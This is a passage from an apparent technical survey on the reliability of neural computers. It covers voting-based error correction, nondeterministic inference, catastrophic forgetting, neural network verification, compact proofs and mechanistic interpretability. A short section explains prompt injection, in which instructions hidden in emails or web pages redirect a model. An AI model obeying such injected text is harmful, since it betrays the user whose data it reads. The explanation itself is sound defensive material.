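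Chen and colleagues don't attribute the whole drop to length, because the longer inputs also differ from the short ones in other ways, such as the size of the numbers and the branches the program takes. Some programs were too hard for the models. On 120 questions about a routine from NetworkX, a library for analysing networks, the best model got 6 right and the others none.

*ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests still newer models on a different task, writing code that builds a three-dimensional scene in which one event has to trigger the next. GPT-6 Astra's score on 13-stage sequences was about a fifth of its score on short ones. The drop was much smaller when the same model worked inside OpenAI's coding tool Codex CLI, so the software around a model can greatly affect its performance on long sequences.

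Researchers can measure these declines, but *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long tasks, concludes that no theory yet predicts how performance falls as tasks get longer.

### Repairing errors by voting

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that allows for models' mistakes by correcting them at every step. MAKER solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each move is a separate request to a language model. The prompt contains only the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model replies with the next move and the new position.

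For each move, the software keeps requesting answers until one has k more votes than any other. With k = 3, it stops after the votes A, A, B, A, A, because A leads by 4 to 1.

Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong one. Take any series of votes in which the right answer wins, and swap right and wrong throughout. The original series is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image, because it contains k more right votes than wrong ones. This ratio is the same for every such series, so the right answer wins with probability

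P = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

and all s steps are right with probability Pˢ. For the 20-disk puzzle, this gives the following chances of a perfect run.

| Accuracy of one answer | No voting | 2 votes ahead | 3 votes ahead | 4 votes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0% | 0% | 34% | 98.9% |
| 99.9% | 0% | 35% | 99.9% | Over 99.99% |

Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without built-in reasoning, and accepted an answer once it led by three votes. They discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format because these were more often wrong. The system completed the puzzle without an error. Each step needs only a few votes, and the required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so runs with many more steps should also be affordable.

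Voting works only if the right answer is the most likely one at every step. Suppose the model is right 40% of the time on some step and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. Requiring a lead of three votes before accepting an answer then gives the right one 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten lowers this to 2%. One such step is enough to ruin a run of a million steps. In the experiment, one step took 18 rounds of voting for no apparent reason. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes, so that the model doesn't repeat a mistake caused by one wording.

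The method also depends on knowing in advance how to divide the task into steps. Voting on whole runs would not work, because a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 1,000-step run without error only about once in 23,000 attempts.

Shortening the context does not replace dividing up the task. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), each doubling of the number of steps multiplied an AI agent's odds of success by about 0.64, or by 0.50 when the researchers compressed the context. *LEAD* (2026) finds that isolating each step makes long runs reliable. One possible explanation for both results is that compression discards details that later steps need, while a good division passes on exactly those details.

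*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) applies voting to MD5, a procedure that turns a file into a 128-bit checksum. MD5 is a strict test because a single wrong bit along the way almost always changes the result. The model had to track the calculation over 196 steps, and voting on the basic operations made the arithmetic reliable.

Needing error correction doesn't rule out a neural computer, since conventional computers also correct bits that occasionally flip in memory. But MAKER stores the state and counts the votes in ordinary software, and it can compare answers because they are short and exact. Two copies of a runtime state made of thousands of continuous numbers would rarely match. A neural computer that used voting would probably need to keep at least part of its state in discrete values, as some compiled networks do.

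### Whether the same machine does the same thing twice

Unlike an ordinary program, a language model usually gives different outputs when it is run repeatedly on the same prompt, partly because it chooses tokens randomly. Always picking the most probable token removes this source of variation, but the outputs can still differ.

The remaining variation comes from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,230 and 4 first, it rounds 1,234 to 1,230, and adding the second 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and then 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. Graphics processors keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the last ones.

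The order changes because a server handles several users' requests together in a batch. Its software divides up the sums differently for large and small batches, to keep all parts of the processor busy. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) identifies this as the main cause, rather than the unpredictable order in which parallel calculations finish, which is the common explanation.

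In its experiment, the company asked Qwen3-235B to write about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always choosing the most probable token. The 1,000 responses included 80 different texts. All the responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". Two tokens were presumably almost equally probable at that point, so a tiny rounding difference could change which one ranked higher, and the rest of the text could then change too.

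The company rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch. All 1,000 texts were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the new version took 42 seconds to handle 1,000 requests instead of 26, although the engineers had not yet put much work into making it fast.

The same approach should work for a neural computer, and people would need something like it to replay a run exactly. But a repeatable machine can still be wrong. A network that always answers 71 to 23 + 45 is repeatable, although the correct sum is 68. Answers that differ between runs can also both be true, as with the two versions of Feynman's birthplace, because Queens is part of New York City.

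A model that gives the same answer on every run can still change its answer when the program's wording changes slightly. Rahmani took the programs that CWM had got wrong and rewrote them in equivalent forms, for example by splitting one long expression into several short ones. CWM's score on CRUXEval rose from 85.0% to 90.4%, a gain of about 43 of the 800 programs. On a conventional computer, these rewrites would not have changed any result. Since Rahmani rewrote only the failures, the experiment doesn't show how many correct answers rewriting would have made wrong.

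### When data acts as an instruction

Language models struggle to behave consistently because they receive instructions and data as tokens in the same sequence. If a user asks for a summary of an email and the email contains an instruction to do something else, the model may follow it. Attackers can exploit this by hiding instructions in web pages or documents, a technique called prompt injection.

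Text in the context can change what a model does even when no attacker put it there. In the experiment by Sinha and colleagues, a model's earlier wrong answers were only a record of past work, but they made later mistakes more likely. The researchers suggest that this is related to in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. The same ability would let users program a neural computer by demonstration, so the machine would have to tell which text is a demonstration to learn from and which is only a record to keep.

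The Qwen3 reasoning models remain stable, which shows that errors in a model's history need not affect its later work. Sinha and colleagues point out that these models don't refer back to their earlier answers when they reason, and that removing the history also helps models that don't reason. In both cases the model relies less on its history, which is safe when it is computing a sum but not when the task depends on something the user said an hour ago.

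Meijer's variables offer stricter protection, because a model can't follow instructions in text it never sees. They work well when the model only has to pass a value along, but not when it has to read the text, for example to summarise an email.

### When new training damages old skills

A neural computer might also change through further training, which would be one way to install a new capability. An ordinary computer writes a new program to unused storage, but training adjusts weights that the network already uses for other things. The loss doesn't penalize the network for getting worse at a skill that the new examples don't exercise. Researchers call the resulting damage catastrophic forgetting.

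Training a model on a skill can even make it worse at that skill, as happened when Sah fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 4B on arithmetic. Other additions to the training data cause no visible damage. When Meta added execution traces to the training of its 8-billion-weight model, the CRUXEval score rose by 29 points, while the score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, went from 18.6% to 18.4%.

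Engineers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into the new training data, or by freezing the existing weights and training only new ones. They can also retest the network on old tasks after each update, although this detects damage only in the skills they test. An update to the weights happens at a known time, and anyone who kept a copy of the old weights can restore them. But a change that enters through the context does not alter the weights, so comparing two versions of the network would not reveal it. Engineers would also need a record of the runtime state to find it.

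## Testing and formal verification of learned computation

When a neural computer passes every test after an update, engineers can use the number of tests to estimate an upper limit on its failure rate. If the machine fails at random on a share p of its tasks, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability is close to e⁻³, or 5%, at p = 3/n, and lower for higher failure rates. After n tests without a failure, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n.

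| Tests passed without a failure | Failure rate could still be | Failures this allows in a billion operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 1 billion | 3 in a billion | 3 |
| 300 billion | 1 in 100 billion | 0.01 |

An ordinary processor performs a billion operations in less than a second, while NeuralOS, at 18 frames per second, would take about 21 months to draw a billion frames. To show that a machine has a 99% chance of getting through a billion operations without an error, testers would need to run about 300 billion tests without a failure. With each frame counted as one test, one copy of NeuralOS would need about 525 years to run them, and a thousand copies would need about six months.

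The rule also assumes that the tests resemble actual use. The Neural GPU, for example, passed many random addition tests but still failed on long carries. A neural computer's failures can also depend on its runtime state, so a million frames drawn just after start-up are weak evidence of how it will behave in the eighth hour of a session. Testers could run whole sessions instead, but then n is the number of sessions, and bounding the failure rate at 1% per session takes 300 flawless eight-hour sessions, or 100 days of running time. The count restarts after each change to the weights, unless someone can show that the change did not affect the tested behaviour.

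Formal verification avoids sampling. It proves mathematically that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated range.

### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem sets a general limit on such proofs. It concerns properties of what a program computes rather than how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

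No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it ever prints "hello". If one could, it could also tell whether any program P finishes. We could write a new program that runs P with its output switched off and then prints "hello". The new program prints "hello" if and only if P finishes, so checking it would tell us whether P finishes. No algorithm can do that for every program, a result that goes back to Turing's paper of 1936–7.

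The theorem applies to Turing-complete neural computers, as it does to every conventional programming language. It doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs. Engineers have proved, for example, that the code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, meets its specification. This was possible partly because the developers wrote the kernel with a proof in mind, whereas gradient descent adjusts weights only to reduce loss.

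Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a machine with finite memory, because a checker could in principle go through all its states. In practice, a neural computer can have too many states to check this way. At 16 bits per number, NeuralOS's recurrent state can take 2²⁶²¹⁴⁴ values, a number with almost 79,000 digits.

### Why conventional parts are easier to verify

Conventional engineers avoid this enumeration by giving each part its own specification. A full adder is a small circuit that adds three bits, a, b and c, and produces a sum bit and a carry bit. Its specification is

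a + b + c = 2 · carry + sum

A circuit that adds one column of two binary numbers takes three bits, one from each number and a carry, so it can be checked on all eight possible inputs. If all eight outputs are correct, then 64 copies of the circuit, each sending its carry to the next, add 64-bit numbers correctly. This follows by induction, because the first column is correct, and if one column sends the correct carry, so does the next. The eight checks and this argument cover all 2¹²⁸ pairs of numbers, including those with long carries.

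Proofs compose in the same way at higher levels. Engineers can verify a processor against its instruction set without knowing which programs people will run, and then reason about a program from its instructions alone. A trained network usually has no such divisions. Nobody has specified what any one layer must do, so there is no claim about that layer to prove, and a small change to one weight can affect every output.

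A network can be built from parts that have specifications. In *neural-baremetal*, a project on Hugging Face, the developer reports assembling a processor's integer arithmetic from small neural networks and checking each one on every possible input. The resulting system boots without an operating system. But a finite table of answers could replace any network that has been checked on every input. Compiled networks also have a specification, which is the program they were compiled from. The difficulty is with networks whose behaviour comes from training on examples.

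### Bounded networks

Researchers can still verify a trained network if they limit its size and its inputs. They usually study networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which turn negative values into zero. They typically check whether any input in a given range can produce a forbidden output. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Solutions to NP-complete problems are easy to check, but every known method for finding them takes exponentially long in the worst case.

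The proof shows that ReLU networks can encode a logic puzzle that is already known to be NP-complete. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The unit

max(0, c − a − b)

outputs 1 when C is true and both A and B are false, which is the only way to violate the condition. Otherwise it outputs 0. Since a network's inputs can also be fractions, the encoding includes a penalty for each variable x:

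x − max(0, 2x − 1)

For inputs from 0 to 1, this term is zero only at 0 and 1. The network adds up these terms, and its output can reach 0 only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for verifying every ReLU network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

Verification is difficult partly because there are so many cases. Each ReLU is either on, passing its sum through, or off, giving zero. With 300 units whose setting depends on the input, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers try to rule out most of them at once by calculating bounds.

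### Bounds through two hidden units

The simplest bounds are intervals. Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, x + 1)

h₂ = max(0, x)

y = h₁ − h₂

The first unit lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1. These bounds alone would allow any output from 0 − 1 = −1 to 2 − 0 = 2. But the output y actually lies between 0 and 1, because it is x + 1 when x is negative and 1 otherwise.

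The interval is too wide because the calculation treats the two units as independent. An output of −1 would require h₁ to be 0, which happens only at x = −1, and h₂ to be 1, which happens only at x = 1. The error grows when the output becomes the next input, as it would in a neural computer's loop.

| Times applied | Interval bounds on the output | True range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 to 2 | 0 to 1 |
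| 2 | −2 to 3 | exactly 1 |
| 3 | −3 to 4 | exactly 1 |
| 10 | −10 to 11 | exactly 1 |

This small machine settles at 1 after two steps, but the interval method gives a wider range at every step. Larger weights can make the bounds grow exponentially.

Verifiers have two main remedies. One is to split the input range. For x below 0, the intervals give an output between 0 and 1, and for x above 0, between 0 and 2. The lower bound is now exact, at the cost of two calculations instead of one. The other remedy is to keep track of how each unit depends on x. Between −1 and 1, h₂ is always at least x and at most (x + 1)/2. Subtracting these lines from h₁, which equals x + 1 here, gives

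(x + 1)/2 ≤ y ≤ 1

The lower line never falls below 0, so the bounds match the true range. In larger networks the bounds usually remain somewhat loose, and the verifier has to split again.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The leading verifiers combine both remedies and run on graphics processors. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 of them performed on the same problems. The main track had 24 sets of problems, up from 16 a year earlier (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems within the time limits, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

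| Networks | Weights | Problems settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 20 of 21 |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of image | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| The image classifier VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

Verification has become much faster. The ACAS Xu problems originally took between seconds and days, and some never finished, but three tools can now settle all 186 in less than two minutes each. The number of weights in a network is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The winning tool did much better on VGG-16 than on transformers with about a two-thousandth of the weights. Transformers are harder partly because attention multiplies values that both depend on the input. The organisers had also removed the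 easy problems from the transformer test, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

NeuralOS has about 2.5 billion weights, 18 times as many as VGG-16 and more than 30,000 times as many as the vision transformers. Those transformers had only two or three layers, and their designers had replaced layer normalization with something easier to verify. Most of the competition's problems also concern a single calculation, whereas NeuralOS generates 1,080 frames a minute, each of which depends on the one before.

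Training a network to be easier to verify usually makes it somewhat less accurate. One of the competition's classifiers, trained this way, recognises 83.5% of test images, and α,β-CROWN could certify the right answer for 66.0% when every pixel value may change by up to 2/255 of its range. A network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8/255 recognises only 57.2%, with 35.5% certified.

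The verifiers themselves have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect or unsupported. The winner gave one such answer, and the tool in fourth place gave 94. Vibecheck, which came second, gave none, although its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. ACT, in tenth place, claimed a proof for all 200 vision-transformer problems. That may be a real advance, but Ladner and colleagues note that few problems in this set have a known counterexample, so the set would do little to expose a tool that wrongly declared everything safe.

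Many verification methods also assume exact arithmetic, but networks run on rounded numbers. A proof can therefore fail for the network as it runs when an output is very close to the permitted limit. The order of addition affects rounding and can vary with a server's workload, so the same network may give slightly different outputs for the same input.

### Shorter proofs from a known mechanism

Bounds like these don't draw on an understanding of how the network solves its task. Someone who has that understanding can sometimes write a much shorter proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with only about 8,300 weights, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The transformers' average accuracy was 99.92%.

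Since there are only 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, running the network on all of them proves how accurate it is. This takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. To find a shorter proof, Gross and colleagues used the fact that the network attends much more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. It gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. If the largest number is 50 and the other three are 49, the 50 gets 53% of the attention. If the others are 48, it gets 80%.

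The order of the numbers hardly matters to the network, so the researchers could replace most inputs with a worst case containing at most three different numbers: the largest, the last in the list and one competitor. If the network gets these simpler inputs right by a large enough margin, it must also get the inputs they replaced right. A second family of proofs uses more information about how the network works and requires checking even fewer cases.

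| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check the simplified inputs | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Use more of the mechanism | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about a four-millionth of the work of the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The third takes a sixteenth of the work of the second, but its guarantee is too weak to be very useful. Every row covers the same networks, so the lower accuracy figures reflect the limits of the proofs.

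The loss comes from small parts of the calculation that the explanation leaves out. In practice they look like noise and barely affect the answers, but a proof has to assume that they combine in the most harmful way, and these worst cases add up from one part of the network to the next. When the researchers bounded some of this noise using only a standard matrix decomposition, the guaranteed accuracy fell to about 3 correct answers in a million. They call this build-up a key obstacle to the method, and it would probably be worse in a network with dozens of layers that runs for thousands of steps.

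Later work uses compact proofs mainly to judge explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a verifier program that takes a model's weights and a proposed explanation and returns a worst-case bound on the model's performance. A faithful explanation gives a tighter bound or a shorter proof than a vague or mistaken one. The paper also cites further studies of compact proofs by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

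### What a neural desktop would have to satisfy

Finding the largest of four numbers has an obvious specification, but it is much less clear what a proof about a neural desktop should establish. In many of the competition's problems, the task is to determine whether a small change to a picture can change the network's answer. A neural desktop could pass such a test and still show the wrong file, provided that small changes to its input didn't change which file it showed.

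A learned computer could be tested against a real one, as researchers did when they scored the prototypes. But the real computer would have to match the learned one in every hidden setting and delay, and sometimes no such computer exists. For example, Rivard and colleagues trained NeuralOS on artificial demonstrations of the game Doom. It learned to simulate launching, playing and closing the game, although Doom was never installed on the Ubuntu system that NeuralOS imitates.

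A more practical specification is a list of rules that relate the user's actions to later screens:

- A saved file keeps its name and exact contents until the user changes or deletes it.
- Text that the user pastes is identical to the text copied.
- Closing and reopening a folder doesn't change what is in it.
- The free disk space changes only when something writes or deletes data.

These rules cover only part of what a desktop does, but people could state them precisely and agree on them. In tests, NeuralOS often lost newly created folders, which violates the third rule. A single counterexample disproves a rule that must always hold, so there is no point in trying to verify this one until NeuralOS improves.

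Proving such a rule about a machine that produces pictures also requires a definition of when a picture shows a given file name. With one fixed font, engineers could compare pixels with stored letters. Otherwise they need a second network to read the screen. The 2026 competition uses a second network in this way for its image generators. One network draws a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance, another estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier checks that the two distances agree. Even after a successful proof, the vehicle in the picture could appear at a different distance, because both networks could be wrong in the same way.

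Checking behaviour consistency requires comparing runs, such as the same session before and after an update. The competition's new specification format, VNN-LIB 2.0, can express properties that involve several networks or several uses of one network. Engineers could therefore specify that an update to the spreadsheet must leave the file manager unchanged, but proving this for a network the size of NeuralOS is far beyond current tools.

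### Checking the answer instead of the machine

For some tasks nobody needs to trust the machine, because its answers are easy to check. Finding two factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 83 and 97 are factors by multiplying them. A program can check a completed Sudoku by looking at each row, column and box, and it can check a proposed route by looking up whether each link exists.

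Mathematical proofs are the most general example. If the machine writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, a small program can check every step against fixed rules. The checker rejects any proof with a wrong step, so the machine itself doesn't have to be reliable. The remaining risks are that the checker has a bug or that the formal theorem differs from what the user meant to ask.

Often only one answer to a yes-or-no question is easy to check. A solution to a logic puzzle can be confirmed quickly, but there is no known short proof, in general, that a puzzle has no solution. The verification competition has the same problem. When two tools disagree, the organisers can run the network on the claimed counterexample, but they have no comparable test for a claim that no counterexample exists. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal is for tools to supply proofs of such claims too.

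An exact check has to run on an exact machine, which in practice means a conventional computer. As with a compiled interpreter, users can then ask why they shouldn't run the whole task on that computer. Checking is most useful when a network is good at finding answers and no ordinary program is, as with many proofs and much programming.

### Learned programs for repeated work

In a related approach, a model writes a program once, and the program then runs on an ordinary processor. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (Suh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies this to repetitive office tasks. An AI agent first attempts the task, and another model turns its actions into code. The code specifies the order of steps, the loops and the variables. It calls a neural network only for things that vary, such as where a button is or whether a dialog is open. Other models evaluate trial runs, and a coding model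 repairs the program when they report a failure.

In one task, the user wanted a blue background on every slide of a presentation. The first program pressed a key combination to select all slides, but this had no effect, so only one slide turned blue. The revised program edits the presentation file directly, reloads it and checks the screen. It worked in all three test runs.

The table compares the agent, which plans every run from scratch, with the finished programs. ScienceBoard contains tasks in scientific software, and OSWorld contains general desktop tasks.

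| Tasks and model | Agent, average run | Agent, all three runs | Program, average run | Program, all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceBoard, GPT-5.6 Terra | 27.0% | 13.6% | 29.2% | 26.0% |
| ScienceBoard, Claude Opus 5 | 38.7% | 29.6% | 48.7% | 42.6% |
| OSWorld, GPT-5.6 Terra | 55.9% | 34.6% | 53.6% | 50.4% |
| OSWorld, Claude Opus 5 | 74.1% | 68.4% | 72.9% | 72.0% |

On OSWorld, the programs succeed slightly less often than the agent in an average run but are much more likely to succeed in every run. Each run costs less than a cent, between 1/217 and 1/15 of what the agent costs, and the savings cover the cost of building the programs after 3 to 27 runs. Programs made from the agent's actions without the repair stage were just as consistent but less often correct. With Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld, they solved 46.7% of tasks in an average run and 45.2% in all three runs.

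The approach did worse on a set of long tasks that take skilled people more than an hour on average. The programs succeeded in all three runs on 16.8% of these tasks, compared with 22.4% for the agent. The programs averaged 970 lines and contained code meant to recompute values that the agent had read from the screen.

Suh and colleagues also added a check before each action that changes something, but a neural network does the checking. To test it, they started correct programs from unexpected screens, which produced 24 actions that the check should have stopped. One model let 17 through. A second let 6 through but also interrupted 9.4% to 25.0% of runs that were going well. With only 24 cases, the second model's true miss rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 47%.

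The models that judged whole runs had trouble locating failures when the evidence wasn't on the screen. On a small set of failures that people had examined by hand, the judge found the step where the run went wrong in 9 of 10 cases when the evidence was visible, and in none of 6 when it wasn't. A neural desktop would have many failures like this, where the evidence is hidden, since most of its files are out of view at any moment.

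### Zero-App OS

Zero-App OS generates its programs on demand. Shimizu (2026), a programmer who tried it, reports in a Japanese technology column that it contains no applications and no file system. The operating system takes up 113 kilobytes and comes with a language model of about 2.5 billion weights. When the user types "tetris", the model writes the game in assembly language, a readable form of processor instructions, and an ordinary processor runs it.

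The processor also checks the program, stopping it if it tries to access memory it isn't allowed to use or contains an invalid instruction. The operating system then sends the error to the model, which rewrites the faulty part and tries again, up to six times. The developer reports that this produced a working program for 18 of 73 test prompts (24.7%). On smaller tasks that required only a local repair, the model succeeded on its first attempt in 18 of 20. No one appears to have confirmed either figure independently.

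Shimizu asked for a picture of the Mandelbrot set, a fractal, but didn't get one. The model kept making pointless changes, such as subtracting 170 from a value and then adding it back. After six attempts the system returned to the command line without crashing, so the isolation worked despite the failure of the generated program.

The processor's check reliably detects an illegal instruction, but a program that draws the wrong fractal, or a tax calculator with the wrong rate, runs without an error. Shimizu suggests saving programs that have worked once, because businesses don't want software that behaves differently each time. Engineers can also test and verify a saved program like any other, which they can't do if the model keeps rewriting it.

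### Tasks without a cheap check

The results of many everyday computer tasks can't be checked quickly. A summary may leave out an important clause, and the only way to find out is to read the whole document. If a search finds no matching emails, any of the emails could be a match it missed. The obvious way to check a long simulation or a year of bookkeeping is to redo the calculation on a trusted computer.

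Stored data is a partial exception. A user can save a document's checksum and compare it with the checksum of the document the neural computer later returns. This takes very little time or space, but it needs an exact program to calculate the checksums and a reliable place outside the neural computer to keep the original one. A checksum can reveal that the document has changed, but the user needs a copy stored elsewhere to recover the original text.

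## Whether the computation inside a network can be read

When an answer is impractical to check, an engineer might try to read the computation that produced it. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what computation a trained network's weights and activations carry out. Activations are the numbers that the network's units produce for a particular input. People might want to read the current contents of a neural computer's state, the algorithm it follows, or a written record of its steps. Researchers have had the clearest success with reading algorithms, though only in very small networks.

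### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two whole numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and then worked out how it added.

The network treats each number as an angle, much like a clock face. On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30°, and three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle instead of the angle itself, so it adds two angles x and y with the identities

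cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

For 10 + 3 on the clock, the angles are 300° and 90°, which gives

cos(x + y) = 0.5 · 0 − (−0.866) · 1 = 0.866

sin(x + y) = −0.866 · 0 + 0.5 · 1 = 0.5

These are the cosine and sine of 30°, the angle that stands for 1. To pick an answer, the network scores every candidate by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. The candidate 1 scores 1, its neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.866, and 7, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

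With 113 numbers on one circle, the closest wrong answer would score 0.998, which is hard to distinguish from the right answer's score of 1. The trained network therefore uses five circles, each with the numbers in a different order, and adds up the scores. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network. The outputs of 433 of its 512 hidden units closely follow a formula made of sines and cosines from a single circle. Replacing these outputs with the formula's values raised the loss by only 3% and did not affect accuracy. Removing any one of the five circles from the network's output raised the loss sharply, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. When the researchers blocked the ten directions through which the hidden units should influence the answer, a sine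 and a cosine for each circle, the network did worse than random guessing.

These tests make it very likely that the account is right, although it leaves 79 hidden units without a good formula. Nanda and colleagues say that the analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models would need automated methods.

The network memorised its training pairs early but failed on most new pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how much of the output came from the five circles and found that the rotation method had been developing since about pass 1,400, which ordinary accuracy tests had missed. The late jump came when the penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers. Without that penalty or something similar, the networks never learned the general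 rule, which fits Musat's argument that small weights favour short programs.

### Different algorithms for the same task

Understanding one network doesn't necessarily explain another that does the same job. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59. One with ordinary attention used the clock method, while another with constant attention weights used a different method, called Pizza.

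The Pizza method averages the two points on the circle. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 10 and 3 lies at 15°, and doubling that angle gives 30°, or 1, the right answer. This is easier for a network with constant attention because it avoids multiplying the two inputs together.

This method fails when two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is the centre, which has no angle. On a clock, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 both give the centre, but the answers are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still cause errors. Using several circles reduces these errors, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, the Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles it got 91.4% right, and the Clock network got them all right.

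Both networks add well when intact, so they can't be told apart by their answers alone. The researchers identified the Pizza method partly from the network's scores for the possible answers. When they isolated one circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula about 75%. Small changes in a network's width or attention strength could switch it from one method to the other, and some networks used more complex methods. An engineer who understands one version of a neural computer may therefore have to repeat the analysis after retraining it.

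*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that these circuits are all versions of one abstract algorithm. If so, new networks would be easier to analyse because researchers would know what to look for. But they would still need each network's details to find its weak spots, such as the nearly opposite pairs.

### Choosing the right coordinates

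Some networks are easier to read than they first appeared. Researchers analysing transformers that multiply modulo a prime found activity at every frequency rather than only a few, which suggested a more complicated algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this apparent complexity to how researchers had arranged the numbers.

Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3.

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
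|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3, modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

To multiply 4 by 6 modulo 7, we can write both numbers as powers of 3 and add their exponents, 4 + 3 = 7. The powers repeat after six steps, so an exponent of 7 is equivalent to 1, and the answer is 3. Ordinary multiplication gives 24, which also leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. The exponent is called the discrete logarithm, and using it turns multiplication into addition that wraps around, as on a clock. When the researchers ordered the numbers by exponent instead of by size, the network's activity was again concentrated in a few frequencies.

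In this case, the right coordinates came from number theory. We have no comparable theory of how a network should represent a folder or a half-typed command, so researchers studying a neural desktop would have to find useful coordinates by experiment.

### Arithmetic in language models

Large language models also do arithmetic, but learn it along with everything else in their training data. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined four of them, mainly Llama 3 8B, on short problems such as "226 − 68 =".

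The researchers used activation patching to find the components that matter. They ran the model on one problem, replaced the output of a single component with its output for another problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how much the answer changed. The important components were a few attention heads, which copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and the feed-forward layers, which produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the outputs of all other components with averages, the model kept 96% of its performance, measured by its score for the correct answer.

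Within the middle and late feed-forward layers, about 200 units per layer, or 1.5%, do most of the computation. Many respond to a simple pattern. One unit is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of all those answers. Others respond to a property of one of the numbers, such as whether it is even. Suppose one unit raises the scores of answers from 150 to 180 and another raises the scores of answers that end in 8. Together they raise the score of 158, the correct answer to 226 − 68, but also those of 168 and 178, so the model needs more units to distinguish among the three. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics" and matched 91% of the important units to at least one type of pattern.

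They then switched off all the units for one pattern at a time. Accuracy on problems that fit the pattern fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, a larger drop than on other problems. This is good evidence that the model uses the patterns. The evidence is less complete than for modular addition, because people chose the pattern categories and a unit counted as matching a pattern if its behaviour overlapped with it by more than 60%. Models that split numbers into single digits might use a different method.

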